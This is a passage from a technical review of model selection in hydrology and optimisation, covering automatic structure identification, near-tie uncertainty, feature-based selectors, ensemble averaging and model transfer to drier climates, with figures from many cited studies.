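Each added choice multiplies the number of possible models, and calibrating them one by one soon takes a lot of computing time. Automatic Model Structure Identification (AMSI) calibrates the structure along with the parameters. Spieler, Lei and Schütze (2022), in *Benchmarking Automatically Identified Model Structures with a Large Model Ensemble*, combine a modular framework with a search algorithm that handles whole numbers and continuous values together. The whole numbers switch processes on or off and select between alternative equations, while the continuous values are the ordinary parameters. The algorithm proposes a set of both, runs the resulting model, compares its KGE with the best so far and tries another set. Auto-WEKA does much the same for machine learning.

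According to the slides Spieler (2022) presented for this work, AMSI can build models with one or two soil stores and up to nine processes, such as the evaporation of rain caught by leaves. Three of the processes come in several versions, and together these choices give 13,824 combinations. No model uses more than 12 parameters, but the search must adjust 29 throughout because a change of structure can make any of them active. A parameter's best value may also differ between structures, which makes the search harder than an ordinary calibration.

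To test AMSI, the researchers separately calibrated 7,488 of these structures on 12 US basins, from semi-arid to humid. They also calibrated 45 established models with more varied designs, and ran AMSI 100 times per basin. They fitted all the models to flows from 1975–2000 and tested them on flows from 1950–1975.

The published benchmark, *Investigating the Model Hypothesis Space* (2024), reports that AMSI found accurate models, with KGE scores comparable to the best of the 45. But AMSI often missed the best structures. In the 2022 slides, which show an earlier stage of the work, its structures overlapped with the top-ranked ones by 9% to 58%, depending on the basin. Missing them made little difference to accuracy, because the top 100 structures in a basin differed by at most 0.033 in KGE, and in one basin by only 0.006. The top 1,000 differed by at most 0.066.

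A model could score highly without being realistic. The benchmark also checked hydrological signatures, statistics that describe how a river behaves, such as the share of its flow that comes from groundwater. In nine of the 12 basins, none of the most accurate models reproduced the observed signatures with errors below 50%. In the other three basins, only a handful of them did.

Spieler and Schütze (2024), in *Testing the Hydrological Adequacy of 7533 KGE Calibrated Conceptual Model Structures*, count a model as accurate if its KGE is within 0.05 of the best in that basin. To be adequate, it must also have errors below 50% in its monthly and yearly mean flows and in ten signatures. Only 57 of some 90,000 combinations of model and basin passed. The low pass rate partly reflects the number of checks, since a model has to pass them all, but an error of 50% is a generous allowance for each one.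 In many of the models that failed, errors had cancelled out in the KGE. For example, too much flow in autumn and too little in spring can still give the right mean over the whole record. The 45 established models had no clear advantage, despite the hydrological knowledge that went into their design.

### One model for all basins, or one for each

If different basins need different models, choosing a model for each one should improve the simulations. Thébault and colleagues tested this with 78 FUSE models on 544 US basins. They calibrated every model in every basin on the years 1989–1998 and used 1999–2009 for evaluation. The score for both was the average of two KGEs:

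KGE_comp = [KGE(Q) + KGE(1/Q)] / 2

The first term uses the flow itself and is most sensitive to floods. The second uses the inverse of the flow, which gives more weight to dry periods.

They compared six strategies, each of which used only the calibration years to choose its models or weights. The simplest used the single model with the highest median score across all basins. Two "mosaics" gave each basin its own model, and the other three strategies averaged the flows from several models.

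| Strategy | Median score, 1999–2009 |
|---|---|
| One model for all basins | 0.68 |
| Best-scoring model in each basin | 0.70 |
| Smallest set of models that are near-ties with the best | 0.69 |
| One average of two models for all basins | 0.70 |
| A separate average of two or three models in each basin | 0.72 |
| An average whose weights change daily | 0.70 |

The choice of a single model still mattered a great deal, because the 78 models' median scores in the evaluation years ranged from 0.29 to 0.69. The chosen model's median score fell from 0.82 in calibration to 0.68 in evaluation, but that was only slightly below the best model's 0.69. The chosen model was a hybrid that matched none of the four established models from which FUSE takes its parts.

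The single model came so close partly because its selection used far more data. It was chosen for its performance across 544 basins and ten years, so lucky scores in a few basins could not decide the result. Choosing a model for one basin relies on ten years of data from one river. By construction, the per-basin choice can't score worse than the single model in calibration, but in some basins it scored much worse in the evaluation years. Thébault and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The largest changes, for better or worse, were mostly in basins where every strategy performed poorly. Some of these basins are very dry or, like the prairie potholes (small, closed hollows in the plains), have processes that the models barely represent.

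The 78 candidates are also similar to one another. All are daily bucket models that treat the catchment as a single unit, use the same weather data and share many of their parts. Choosing a model for each basin might help more if the pool included neural networks or detailed physical models. Thébault and colleagues therefore advise caution about concluding that one model can serve everywhere.

Averaging models did slightly better than picking one, since the errors of two models can partly cancel. The most elaborate strategy gained no more than the simple ones. Each day, it gave more weight to the models that had done best in past periods with similar flows. It ranked the models individually, without testing which ones worked well together, and it used absolute error while the evaluation used KGE.

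The median scores also hide differences between basins. The single model was clearly worse than the separate averages in 22% of basins. For any two strategies, however, the scores were too close to distinguish in at least 69% of basins, given the uncertainty in the scores.

### How a few days decide a score

NSE and KGE both depend heavily on the largest errors, which cluster in a few floods, so a ten-year record of more than 3,600 daily flows provides less evidence for comparing two models than its length suggests. On the Guadalupe, Clark and colleagues found that 10 of the 4,018 days in the calibration period accounted for about 70% of the total squared error. *Development of a large-sample watershed-scale hydrometeorological data set for the contiguous USA* (2015) finds that such days are more common in arid basins with little snow.

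A model's score therefore depends on which years happen to be in the record. *The Abuse of Popular Performance Metrics in Hydrologic Modeling* (Clark, Vogel and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers must measure this sampling uncertainty whenever they compare models. The usual method is a bootstrap. From a ten-year record, the software draws ten years at random with replacement, so some years appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on this artificial record and repeats the process 1,000 times. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these scores shows how much the result depends on the years. Drawing whole years preserves the seasons and keeps each flood together with the days around it.

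Suppose a ten-year record contains one year with a great flood. Model A has a squared error of 10 in each ordinary year and 150 in the flood year, for a total of 240. Model B has 12 in each ordinary year and 100 in the flood year, for a total of 208. B has the higher NSE because its total error is lower and the denominator is the same for both models. A bootstrap sample of ten years has a 0.9^10, or about 35%, chance of leaving out the flood year. A has the lower error in those samples, 100 against 120, and B has the lower error in all the others. The flood year therefore decides which model is chosen, although A fits the other nine years better.

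### When near-ties count as ties

Knoben, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes*, asked how many models a country needs if differences smaller than this uncertainty don't count. They took 36 models that earlier work had calibrated on 559 US basins. The models ranged from a single bucket with one parameter to designs with six stores and 15 parameters. In each basin, they found the model with the best validation KGE and computed the bootstrap range of that score. They treated any other model whose score fell within that range as equivalent to the best. The method worked in 555 basins but not in the other four, which had years without any flow.

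On the Satsop River in Washington State, where the flow follows a regular seasonal pattern, the range was narrow and only a handful of models were equivalent to the best. On Millers Creek in Texas, where a few irregular floods dominate the record, all 36 models were equivalent, as they were in seven basins overall. Every model was equivalent to the best in more than 50 basins.

If the selector took the highest score, almost every one of the 36 models would be chosen for at least one basin. Knoben and colleagues listed the basins where each model was equivalent to the best, then used an optimiser to find the fewest models whose lists together covered all the basins. Four models covered more than 95% of the basins and ten covered them all. One model alone covered almost two-thirds, though it had the best score in only slightly more than 70 basins. It has no snow component, so it is unlikely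 to do well where much snow falls, but the second and third models in the set do have one.

The researchers repeated the analysis for low flows, calibrating the models on the inverse of the flow. They needed eight models for 95% of the basins and 19 for all of them, and these only partly overlapped with the earlier selection. A small set of models chosen for floods may therefore work poorly for droughts.

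The test may count too many ties. It uses only the best model's range, so another model could fall just inside it by luck. It also doesn't account for the models being scored on the same floods. If a bad year lowers both models' scores equally, each score is uncertain but the difference between them may not be. Resampling the same years for both models and calculating the difference would separate some pairs that this rule counts as tied. But the AMSI benchmark found the same crowding without any bootstrap. Knoben and colleagues note that between 378 and 2,100 of its structures came within 0.05 KGE of the best in each basin, with very different internal behaviour.

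A selector that always returns the top scorer shows the user one model with a good score, whether that model leads by 0.2 or by 0.001. In the second case, the data aren't enough to tell the candidates apart. A map of the winners can therefore seem to show which model suits which landscape when much of the pattern is noise. When Thébault and colleagues gave each basin its top scorer, they used 57 of the 78 models. When they counted near-ties as ties, a typical basin had 28 equivalent models, and eight models were enough to cover the whole country. The simpler map lowered the median score by only 0.01.

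Ties are harmless until conditions change and the tied models' predictions diverge. A selector could report every model that the data can't rule out and leave the final choice to other evidence, such as field knowledge of how the catchment works. It could also select no model. *Identification of dominant hydrological mechanisms using Bayesian inference* (Prieto, Kavetski and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a statistical test that can end without a selection. When the method identifies a mechanism, it is usually right, but it identifies one less often when the errors in streamflow are large.

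The AMSI benchmark and the studies by Thébault and colleagues and by Knoben and colleagues all tested models on new years in the same basins, not in new regions. Each model kept the parameters fitted to the river it was tested on, and in the study by Thébault and colleagues the fitting and test periods both included relatively wet and dry years. A wrong choice did little harm in these tests, but that may not hold in ungauged basins or a changed climate, a question Thébault and colleagues leave to future work.

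### How hydrologists choose

People don't usually run 78 models before choosing one. For *Legacy, rather than adequacy, drives the selection of hydrological models* (2018), Addor and Melsen searched the abstracts of 1,529 papers published between 1991 and 2018 that used one of seven well-known models. They recorded each first author's institute and any words describing the study's purpose, landscape and scale.

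Institutes with at least five papers used their favourite model in 74% of their papers on average, so the first author's institute was usually enough to predict the model. The University of Washington used VIC, whose development American institutes lead, in 92% of its papers, and Sweden's meteorological institute used HBV, a model popular in Scandinavia, in 94%. Addor and Melsen compare the 74% with the 14% they would expect if institutes had no favourite. That baseline is too low, because chance alone gives every institute a most-used model. An institute that picked at random for five papers would use its most common model in about 40% of them on average, so 74% still shows a strong preference.

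The purpose of a study had much less influence. Five of the seven models appeared in both tropical and alpine studies, and most were used for floods, droughts and water management alike. The seven are fairly similar, so a wider selection might have shown clearer differences.

Choosing a model out of habit has advantages. Hydrologists who have used one model for years can set it up quickly, trace suspicious results to their source and improve its code. Their experience may also help them notice failures that a validation score wouldn't show. But they rarely find out whether another model would have done better, because setting up each rival separately is slow and expensive. Addor and Melsen recommend modular frameworks such as FUSE for this reason. Thébault and colleagues add that forecasting agencies often keep their old model because their training, backup systems and data feeds are hard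 to adapt to a different one.

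## Predicting the best method from a description of the problem

An ungauged basin has no flow record on which to compare models. A feature-based selector can still choose a model for it, because the selector has learned from gauged basins how measured features such as aridity and soil depth relate to each model's score. Where no validation data exist, this is the only way to choose by expected score. The alternatives are to apply one model everywhere or rely on expert judgement.

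### From features to a choice

*A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (Cenikj, Nikolikj and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for predicting how well optimisation algorithms will perform. These algorithms look for the lowest value of a function that they can only evaluate point by point. Researchers run every candidate algorithm on a varied set of functions and record a score, such as the lowest value it finds within a fixed number of evaluations. They also evaluate each function at a sample of points and compute features from the results, such as how the values are distributed and how rugged the function is. Then they train a model to predict the scores from the features.

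The trained model can be a classifier that predicts the best algorithm or several suitable ones, a ranking model that puts the algorithms in order, or a regression model that predicts a score for each. Scores are the most informative because they also show the predicted gap between the best algorithm and the others.

A selector is worth having only if it beats a baseline called the single best solver. This baseline takes the method with the best average score on the known problems and uses it for every new problem.

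For a river, the simplest feature for predicting the best model is location. A NextGen tool documented in NGWPC's *Formulation Regionalization* combines several measures of fit into one score for each model at each gauge. It then totals or averages each model's scores over a spatial unit and picks the model with the highest result. Users can set a tolerance for near-ties and have the tool pick the model that needs less computation. The method depends on neighbouring basins behaving alike, because a steep forested valley and the plain below get the same model if both lie in the same unit.

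### Choosing river models for NextGen

Frame and colleagues used many more attributes to choose among four models in 495 US basins from CAMELS, a national research dataset. The models were the National Water Model, CFE (a simplified version of it), a linear regression that predicts flow directly from precipitation, and an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that retains information about past weather.

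Their random forest predicts the normalised NSE of each model, which squeezes the NSE into the range from 0 to 1:

NNSE = 1 / (2 − NSE)

A perfect match gives 1, and a model no better than the mean flow gives 0.5. The selector can pick the model with the highest predicted score, or it can combine the simulated flows Qᵢ into a weighted ensemble:

Q\* = Σᵢ (NNSEᵢ / Σⱼ NNSEⱼ) × Qᵢ

The ensemble drops any model whose predicted score is more than 0.2 below the highest, then weights the rest in proportion to their predicted scores. Suppose the forest predicts scores of 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50 for four models. The ensemble drops the last model and gives the others weights of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. If those three simulate flows of 10, 14 and 12 cubic metres per second, the ensemble gives 11.9, while a plain average of the three gives 12.0. The weights barely differ among good models, so the forest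 helps mainly by excluding bad ones.

Frame and colleagues tested the forest on basins outside its training set. They compared the model it predicted to be best and the weighted ensemble with the best actual model, which can be identified only once the scores are known. In basins with an NNSE above about 0.6, equivalent to an NSE of 0.33, the ensemble closely matched the best actual model. In harder basins, they describe the ensemble as the most effective approach. It also generally beat the LSTM, the strongest single model. Picking one model per basin was less successful, and they note that earlier studies had also struggled to identify the best one with machine learning. In an earlier three-model version, described in *Automated Decision Support for Model Selection in the Nextgen National Water Model* (2022), the weighted ensemble also improved on the forest's single picks.

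A high success rate can be misleading, as a still earlier version with only the LSTM and CFE shows. Deardorff, Modaresi Rad and colleagues (2022), in *National Water Center Innovators Program Summer Institute Report 2022*, report that the forest picked the better model in 81% of the 495 basins, but it picked the LSTM in 458 of them. These figures imply that the LSTM was better in between 74% and 88% of basins, so always picking the LSTM might have done as well as the forest or better. The forest's typical error in predicting NNSE was 0.133 for the LSTM and 0.106 for CFE, which can easily exceed the difference between two models in the same basin.

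### Averaging as a hedge

An ensemble limits the damage from a wrong choice. Suppose models A and B have mean squared errors of 4 and 9. A selector with no information about which is better can pick one at random, for an expected error of 6.5. The average of the two simulations never has a higher mean squared error than that. If B's error is always 1.5 times A's, the average has a mean squared error of 6.25. If the two models' errors are unrelated and average out to zero, it is 3.25, which is lower than A's, so an ensemble can beat even a perfect selector that must return a single model.

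Averaging can be less accurate than selection when the selector correctly identifies the best model. With the shared errors in the example, averaging raises the error from 4 for A alone to 6.25. It also requires running several models in every basin, which Frame and colleagues warn could cancel out the time saved by using a fast model such as CFE. If all the candidates omit the same process, such as the slow release of water from a glacier, their errors will be in the same direction and averaging will not remove them.

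### Why the NextGen test is easier than an ungauged basin

The test basins came from the same national dataset as the training basins, so the results support using the forest to fill gaps between US gauges. They are weak evidence that it would work in a country with different soils and climate, or for basins much smaller than any in the dataset.

Frame and colleagues also fitted three of the four models to the same basins on which they scored them, an advantage those models would lose in ungauged basins. Only the LSTM was scored on basins withheld from its training. A forest trained on these scores learns how well a calibrated CFE performs, but in an ungauged basin the CFE has to use parameters borrowed from other basins.

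Suppose that in one kind of basin the calibrated CFE has an NNSE of 0.75 and the LSTM has 0.70, so the forest learns to select CFE there. If CFE drops to 0.60 with borrowed parameters, the forest picks the wrong model in every ungauged basin of that kind, and its predicted score of 0.75 does not reveal the error. A fairer test would withhold each basin's flow record from all four models and from the forest.

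### What basin attributes can predict

A much larger study had little success in predicting which of two flood models would do better. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compared an LSTM trained on data from 5,680 gauges with GloFAS, the European Union's global flood forecasting system. It scored both models by F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of actual floods that the model predicted). The LSTM beat GloFAS at 70% of gauges for floods of a size expected every two years.

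They then trained a random forest to predict from basin attributes which of the two would do better. Although they balanced the training sample to keep the more frequent winner from dominating, the forest usually predicted the LSTM, even in 70% of the cases where GloFAS was better. A selector built on this forest would mostly make the same choices as always using the LSTM.

The attributes did help predict how well each model would perform separately. Forests that predicted whether a model would score above its own average were right 73% of the time for the LSTM and 71% for GloFAS, compared with 50% by chance. Predicting which model would do better was harder, probably because the two tend to fail in the same places. Both do worse in arid basins, where flow comes in short, sharp peaks. Aridity therefore helps to predict either score, but much of its effect cancels out in the difference between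 them, which is what a selector needs to predict. Nearing and colleagues used the same approach to map the LSTM's expected skill in 1.03 million basins. Users can see from such a map where a forecast may be weak, but not which model to use instead.

Massmann (2019), in *Identification of factors influencing hydrologic model performance using a top‐down approach*, ran eight bucket models of increasing complexity on 574 US basins. One target was to reproduce the overall distribution of daily flows, regardless of timing. Among basins where at least one model reached the required score, only about 3% of the wettest needed one of the two most complex models, compared with 66% of the driest. Aridity therefore gives some indication of how complex a model has to be, at least within this family of models.

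But the link between attributes and scores was not the same everywhere. Scores fell fairly consistently across the country as aridity and the share of flow from groundwater increased, but in the West the pattern for elevation depended on snow. The models did worse at higher elevations in western basins with little snow, and better at higher elevations in snowy ones. A predictor trained only on the basins with little snow would wrongly expect scores to fall with elevation in the snowy basins.

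### Selectors for optimisation algorithms

Researchers in optimisation can test transfer more directly, because they can run every algorithm on every problem and see which performs best. The results on academic problems have been poor. *Landscape Features in Single-Objective Continuous Optimization* (Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues, 2025) compared several sets of features, including some learned by neural networks, and found that none generalised well to unfamiliar problems.

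Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, extended the test to practical problems. They used two academic benchmarks, BBOB and CEC, which consist of mathematical functions with known properties. To these they added 400 robotics problems, in which a robot must move through a set of positions, and 400 problems of planning a drone's path around obstacles. They ran eight algorithms ten times on each problem, with 6 to 30 variables to optimise, and scored each run as:

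s = (y − b) / (w − b)

Here y is the lowest value the algorithm found, and b and w are the best and worst results among all eight algorithms. The best algorithm gets 0 and the worst gets 1. A selector's performance is 1 minus its mean selection regret on this scale.

The selector was a random forest with 62 features. The researchers trained it on one source at a time and tested it on all four. The baseline ignored the features and predicted each algorithm's mean training score for every problem, so it always chose the same algorithm.

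| Variables | Main cases where the selector beat the baseline on another source |
|---|---|
| 6 | CEC to drones |
| 12 | BBOB and CEC to drones |
| 18 | BBOB and CEC to drones; robotics to BBOB and CEC |
| 24 and 30 | Training on robotics, by about 0.1 to 0.2 |

In most other combinations the features gave little or no advantage. The main exception was the move from CEC to drones, with gains of up to 0.8 on problems with six variables. This must be partly because the baseline was so bad there. Performance can't exceed 1, so a gain of 0.8 means that the baseline scored 0.2 or less. The algorithm that did best on CEC was therefore close to the worst choice for those drone problems, and the features gave the forest enough information to avoid it.

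This success also depended on how the researchers prepared the features, with the largest gains coming when they left the variables and function values in their original units. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, which earlier work had recommended for better transfer, cut the gain to between 0.1 and 0.4. Cenikj and colleagues suggest that rescaling removed useful information about absolute size. A user with no results from drone problems could not have known which version to trust.

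### How a selector comes to favour one algorithm

On problems with six variables, the forest trained on BBOB chose one algorithm 90% of the time, and the forest trained on drones chose a different one 96% of the time. Each forest's usual choice was the algorithm with the best average score in its training data. When one method wins or nearly wins on most training problems, predicting it every time is close to optimal, and the forest gains little by using the features. The forest then does nearly the same thing as the baseline, which always chooses the method with the best average, and performs about as well as the baseline on new problems too.

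This can lead to poor performance, because the algorithm that the drone-trained forest favoured was typically among the weakest across the study as a whole. The drone problems gave the forest little basis for learning when to choose another. The output can also seem more tailored than it is, because the selector computes 62 features and makes a new prediction for each problem, even if that prediction hardly ever changes.

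Training on all four sources together worked better, and every version of the forest then beat the baseline. No single algorithm suits all the sources, so the forest can gain from using the features. The mixed training set also contains examples from every source in the test.

A comparison of the features suggests how the mixed forest may have worked. Cenikj and colleagues pooled the problems from two sources at a time, paired each problem with a close neighbour, and counted the pairs that joined different sources. Apart from the two academic benchmarks, the sources hardly overlapped. This separation hurts a forest trained on only one source, but it helps one trained on all of them, which can identify a problem's source and select the method that worked on similar problems there. The result is good evidence for collecting more varied training problems. It doesn't show that the mixed forest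 would succeed on a fifth source, because the researchers didn't hold out a source for testing.

### Learning to select for shifted data

*OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2025) presents a selector designed for distribution shift. It chooses among five ways of training a classifier when some groups are rare: ordinary training, duplicating examples from rare groups, discarding examples from common ones, focusing on the group with the highest loss, and requiring a wider margin for rare groups.

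To get enough training cases, they created 720 small datasets from CelebA, a collection of labelled celebrity photographs. In some of these, the task was to tell whether a person's mouth was open, and lipstick was a misleading clue. They varied the number of photographs in each group to control how often the clue agreed with the answer and how unbalanced the answers and the clue were. They trained classifiers with all five methods on every dataset and recorded each classifier's error on the group it got wrong most often. They then trained a small neural network to predict which methods would come within 5 percentage points of the best. Its inputs were the three measures of imbalance, the size of the dataset and how easily a classifier could detect the misleading clue.

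The table gives the average worst-group error, in per cent, for classifiers built on one standard image network. The selector learned only from CelebA. The fixed method is the one that did best on average in the selector's training data.

| Test datasets made from | Perfect choice | Learned selector | Fixed method | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.9 | 47.7 | 51.3 | 53.4 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 36.4 | 39.0 | 42.4 | 43.1 |
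| Colored-MNIST (digits) | 21.1 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| OfficeHome (household objects) | 14.8 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 19.3 |

The selector achieved 56% of the possible improvement over the fixed method on new CelebA datasets and 57% on MetaShift. On OfficeHome it achieved only 9%, or 30% with a different image network. The OfficeHome datasets kept their natural imbalances, whereas Jiang and Teney set the imbalances in the other three by the same procedure as in training. The selector's advantage is also smaller against the fixed method that did best on the test data. Always discarding examples from common groups gave 49.8% on CelebA and 40.1% on MetaShift, only 2.1 and 1.1 points worse than the selector.

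The selector also beat an equal average of the methods' predictions, which takes several times as much computation. An equal average includes methods that don't suit the data, unlike the successful river ensemble, which first drops the models with low predicted scores.

This selector probably transferred between kinds of images because each of its features bears directly on how the methods work. For instance, discarding common examples can correct a severe imbalance but leaves too little data if the dataset is small, and simplified versions of the selector learned roughly this rule. A selector that Jiang and Teney trained on generic properties, such as the number of classes, did worse on CelebA, MetaShift and OfficeHome.

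They state that good choices are not guaranteed for shifts outside the range seen in training, and they leave tests on real applications, such as those in WILDS, to future work. Their measures of shift describe imbalance within the training data, which a user can calculate or estimate before deployment, so they would not reflect a new climate or an unmapped type of soil.

### Unfamiliar features and uninformative features

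A feature-based selector can fail when a new problem's features lie outside the range of its training data. A decision tree splits basins at learned thresholds and returns the average score of the training basins in the same group. If a new basin is far drier than any in the training data, the tree groups it with the driest training basins and returns their average. A random forest averages many such trees, so its prediction always looks like an ordinary score. A selector can also fail when people calculate the features differently. Frame and colleagues cite earlier work in which slight differences in how basin attributes were calculated severely degraded an LSTM's performance. A basin's features may therefore fall outside the training range, or misleadingly within it, just because another country maps its soils differently.

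In *Generalization Ability of Feature-based Performance Prediction Models*, Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues (2024) found that predictions of algorithm performance tended to be more accurate when the training and test collections were statistically more similar. However, when Cenikj and colleagues made the sources overlap more by rescaling the features or computing them from fewer points, selection didn't consistently improve.

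A selector can also fail on familiar problems if the features don't determine which method is best. Suppose 100 basins have identical features, and model A is best in 60 of them and model B in 40. The most accurate possible selector picks A every time and is wrong in 40 basins. Adding thousands more basins with the same features would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce the share of wrong choices. These errors matter less when A and B perform almost equally well.

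In *On the Structural (Dis)agreement of Landscape Representations in Black-Box Optimization*, Gjorgjieva, Tuba and colleagues (2026) described 8,280 optimisation problems using four different sets of features, then grouped similar problems under each set. The groupings differed markedly, so two problems that look alike in one description may look unrelated in another. None of the four sets fully captured how well two families of algorithms performed. Cenikj and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same algorithms performed differently on problems with similar features.

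The two causes need different remedies. Training data from the missing regions can make a new basin familiar, but if the features are uninformative, the selector needs a different kind of measurement. In optimisation, this can be an algorithm's behaviour during a short trial run. For a river, the nearest equivalent would be a temporary gauge, but the basin would then no longer be completely ungauged.

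## Hydrological models in changed climates and record floods

Choosing the wrong model for a basin did little harm in the tests above, where the fitting years and the test years had a similar climate. Hydrologists can make the test harder by picking fitting and test years with different climates, or by giving a model a heavier storm than any on record.

### Calibrating on wet years and testing on dry ones

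A split-sample test calibrates a model on one part of a river's record and scores it on the rest. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, argued that the test should be as difficult as the model's intended job. If the job involves a change of climate, the two parts of the record should have different climates. In this differential split-sample test, a hydrologist who expects a drier future calibrates the model on wet years and tests it on dry ones. One who expects a wetter future does the reverse. Klemeš treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model.

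Most users of the test compare two or three contrasting periods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of climate from other peculiarities of those years. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, tried every combination instead. They took 216 basins in southeast Australia, most with records from 1974 to 2006, and calibrated three bucket models on every ten-year window. They then ran each calibrated model on every window that didn't overlap with its own, which came to an average of 125 tests per basin. Their measure of the damage was:

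MRC = E(D → R) / E(R → R) − 1

D is the period used to calibrate the parameters, R is the period on which the model runs, and E is the model's error on R. A value of 0.2 means the error is 20% larger than with parameters calibrated on R. The measure is selection regret as a fraction of the lowest achievable error, where the candidates are parameter sets.

The median error rose by 18% to 20% even between calibration and test decades with the same mean rainfall. When the calibration decade had 15% more rain than the test decade, the median rise was about 30% for two of the models and 40% for the third. The error rose less when the calibration decade was the drier one. Differences in temperature had no comparable effect, probably because water supply limits evaporation in these basins more than energy supply does.

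Models calibrated on a wetter decade overestimated the mean flow, and models calibrated on a drier one underestimated it. The bias averaged about 20% when rainfall differed by 10% to 20% and potential evapotranspiration by 1% to 2%. Small errors in the water balance can cause a bias this large because only about 15% of the rain in a typical basin there becomes runoff. If 1,000 mm of rain falls and 150 mm runs off, a model that underestimates evaporation by 30 mm, or 3.5%, can overestimate the flow by 20%.

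All three models erred in the same direction, so switching between them would have changed the size of the error without removing it. Results differed much more between basins than between models. On the Rose River, the simulated flows were similar whichever decade was used for calibration. On Pranjip Creek, wetter calibration decades almost always produced higher simulated flows. Coron and colleagues could not relate the size of the errors to the basins' characteristics, although the largest errors occurred where little of the rain becomes runoff. A selector may therefore struggle to judge from those characteristics whether a model will remain accurate.

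### Good parameters that calibration passed over

Results like these can suggest that the models' equations are unsuited to a drier climate. In *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*, Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016) examined another explanation, that the equations may be able to simulate a drought with some parameter values but calibration picks different ones.

One study tested five bucket models in 86 Australian basins. In each basin, it set aside the seven consecutive years with the lowest flow, which mostly fell within the Millennium Drought of about 1997 to 2009. It calibrated each model to maximize the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE) in the remaining years, then scored it in the dry ones. Every model had a median KGE of at least 0.8 in calibration. But the two models with the best calibration scores, GR4J and a modified version of it, had a negative KGE in the dry years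 in more than a quarter of the basins.

The researchers then searched for parameter sets that did well in both periods. They kept each set that no other set could beat in one period without doing worse in the other. These sets form a Pareto front. On the Rocky River in South Australia, ordinary calibration of a model called IHACRES gave a KGE of 0.84 in the calibration years and 0.58 in the dry years. The front also contained parameter sets that scored above 0.8 in both, so a loss of less than 0.04 in the calibration years would have brought a gain of more than 0.2 in the dry years.

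The table covers all 430 combinations of model and basin.

| KGE required in both periods | Ordinary calibration succeeded | It failed, but an adequate set existed | The search found no adequate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 148 | 155 | 127 |
| 0.8 | 83 | 120 | 227 |

At the lower standard, 55% of the model's apparent failures were therefore calibration failures, compared with 35% at the higher standard.

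These are selection failures because calibration selects from a pool of candidate parameter sets. In the cases in the middle column of the table, the pool contained an adequate set, but calibration selected a different one. On the Rocky River, the two sets had nearly equal scores until the climate changed.

The ranking of two models can also reverse when the climate changes. On Home Creek in Victoria, the SACRAMENTO model had a KGE of 0.90 in the calibration years and IHACRES had 0.88, so a selector would choose SACRAMENTO. In the dry years, SACRAMENTO scored 0.51 and IHACRES 0.92.

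An ordinary split-sample test can also hide an improvement to a model. The modified GR4J has extra equations for basins that store water over several years. On the Rocky River, the original and modified versions had similar scores after ordinary calibration, so the changes seemed to make no difference. The Pareto fronts showed that the modified version could reach better compromises between performance in wet and dry conditions.

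However, the search used the drought data to find the robust parameter sets, so nobody could have run it before the drought. The search shows that the pool contained better candidates, but not that any rule based on earlier data would have found them. Fowler and colleagues say this and don't recommend the search for calibrating models. Some of the sets may also have scored well for the wrong reasons. On the Harvey River in Western Australia, a set that scored well in both periods still had a bias that drifted considerably from decade to decade. In 12 of the 86 basins, none of the five models could reach 0.7 in both periods, even with the search. These basins tended to be drier and flatter and to have had more severe droughts.

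### Adding the drought to the calibration data

Including the drought in the calibration record barely improved simulations of it in *“Naïve” inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient* (Trotter, Saft and colleagues, 2021), which tested five bucket models in 155 basins in Victoria. With parameters calibrated on the years before 1997, the models' median KGE during the drought ranged from 0.17 for GR4J to 0.63 for IHACRES. Adding the drought years, which made up 29% of the combined record on average, raised the median by an average of only 0.012. Calibrating on the drought alone gave much better scores for the drought than calibrating on the earlier years, and adding the drought years to the earlier record closed only 1.9% of that gap on average.

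This result is striking because the models had an advantage: the test years were already in their calibration data. One possible reason is that the wetter years still dominate the score, even though the objective gave extra weight to low flows, because it treated the whole record as one series. Scoring shorter periods separately and averaging the results would prevent a few wet years from determining which model is selected, and Trotter and colleagues cite earlier work in which this did better than other methods.

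The other possible reason is that no single parameter set can fit both regimes. In two-thirds of these basins, the relation between rainfall and runoff shifted during the drought, and only half of those basins recovered in the following decade. If the same rain produces less flow than before, a model with fixed parameters and no process that explains the change must be wrong in at least one period.

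### Whether the ranking of models changes

The two drought studies suggest that the ranking of models can change between wetter and dry years. In the study by Fowler and colleagues, GR4J and its modified version fitted the wetter years best, but IHACRES did better than either in the dry years. In the Victorian study, IHACRES also came first during the drought, and GR4J came last. The two studies aren't independent, since they cover much of the same drought and share some researchers.

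An Irish study found more stable rankings. In *Transferability of hydrological models and ensemble averaging methods between contrasting climatic periods*, Broderick, Matthews and colleagues (2016) tested six bucket models on 37 rivers. They trained each model once on three of the six wettest years and once on dry years, and tested it both times on the other three wet years. They then repeated the experiment with wet and dry years swapped.

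Performance usually fell when the training and test years had different climates, especially when models trained on wet years were tested on dry ones. But the models that did well after training on similar years generally also did well after training on different ones. HBV or GR4J ranked first by NSE in 118 of 148 tests. Rankings by error in total flow were much less consistent, and GR4J was sometimes among the worst.

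The choice of dry years probably explains some of the difference from Australia. The Irish years did not have to be consecutive, so groundwater could recover between them, whereas the Australian drought lasted long enough to change the way many basins responded to rain. The method may also explain some of the difference. Broderick and colleagues kept the best 1,000 of 10,000 parameter sets for each model and used a weighted median of their simulations. This prevented one fragile parameter set from ruining a model's result, which can happen after ordinary calibration.

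They also tested averages of the six models. The best method, which fits the models' weights by least squares, beat the best single model in 51% to 86% of cases by NSE. For total flow, each averaging method generally beat the best single model in at most 20% of cases.

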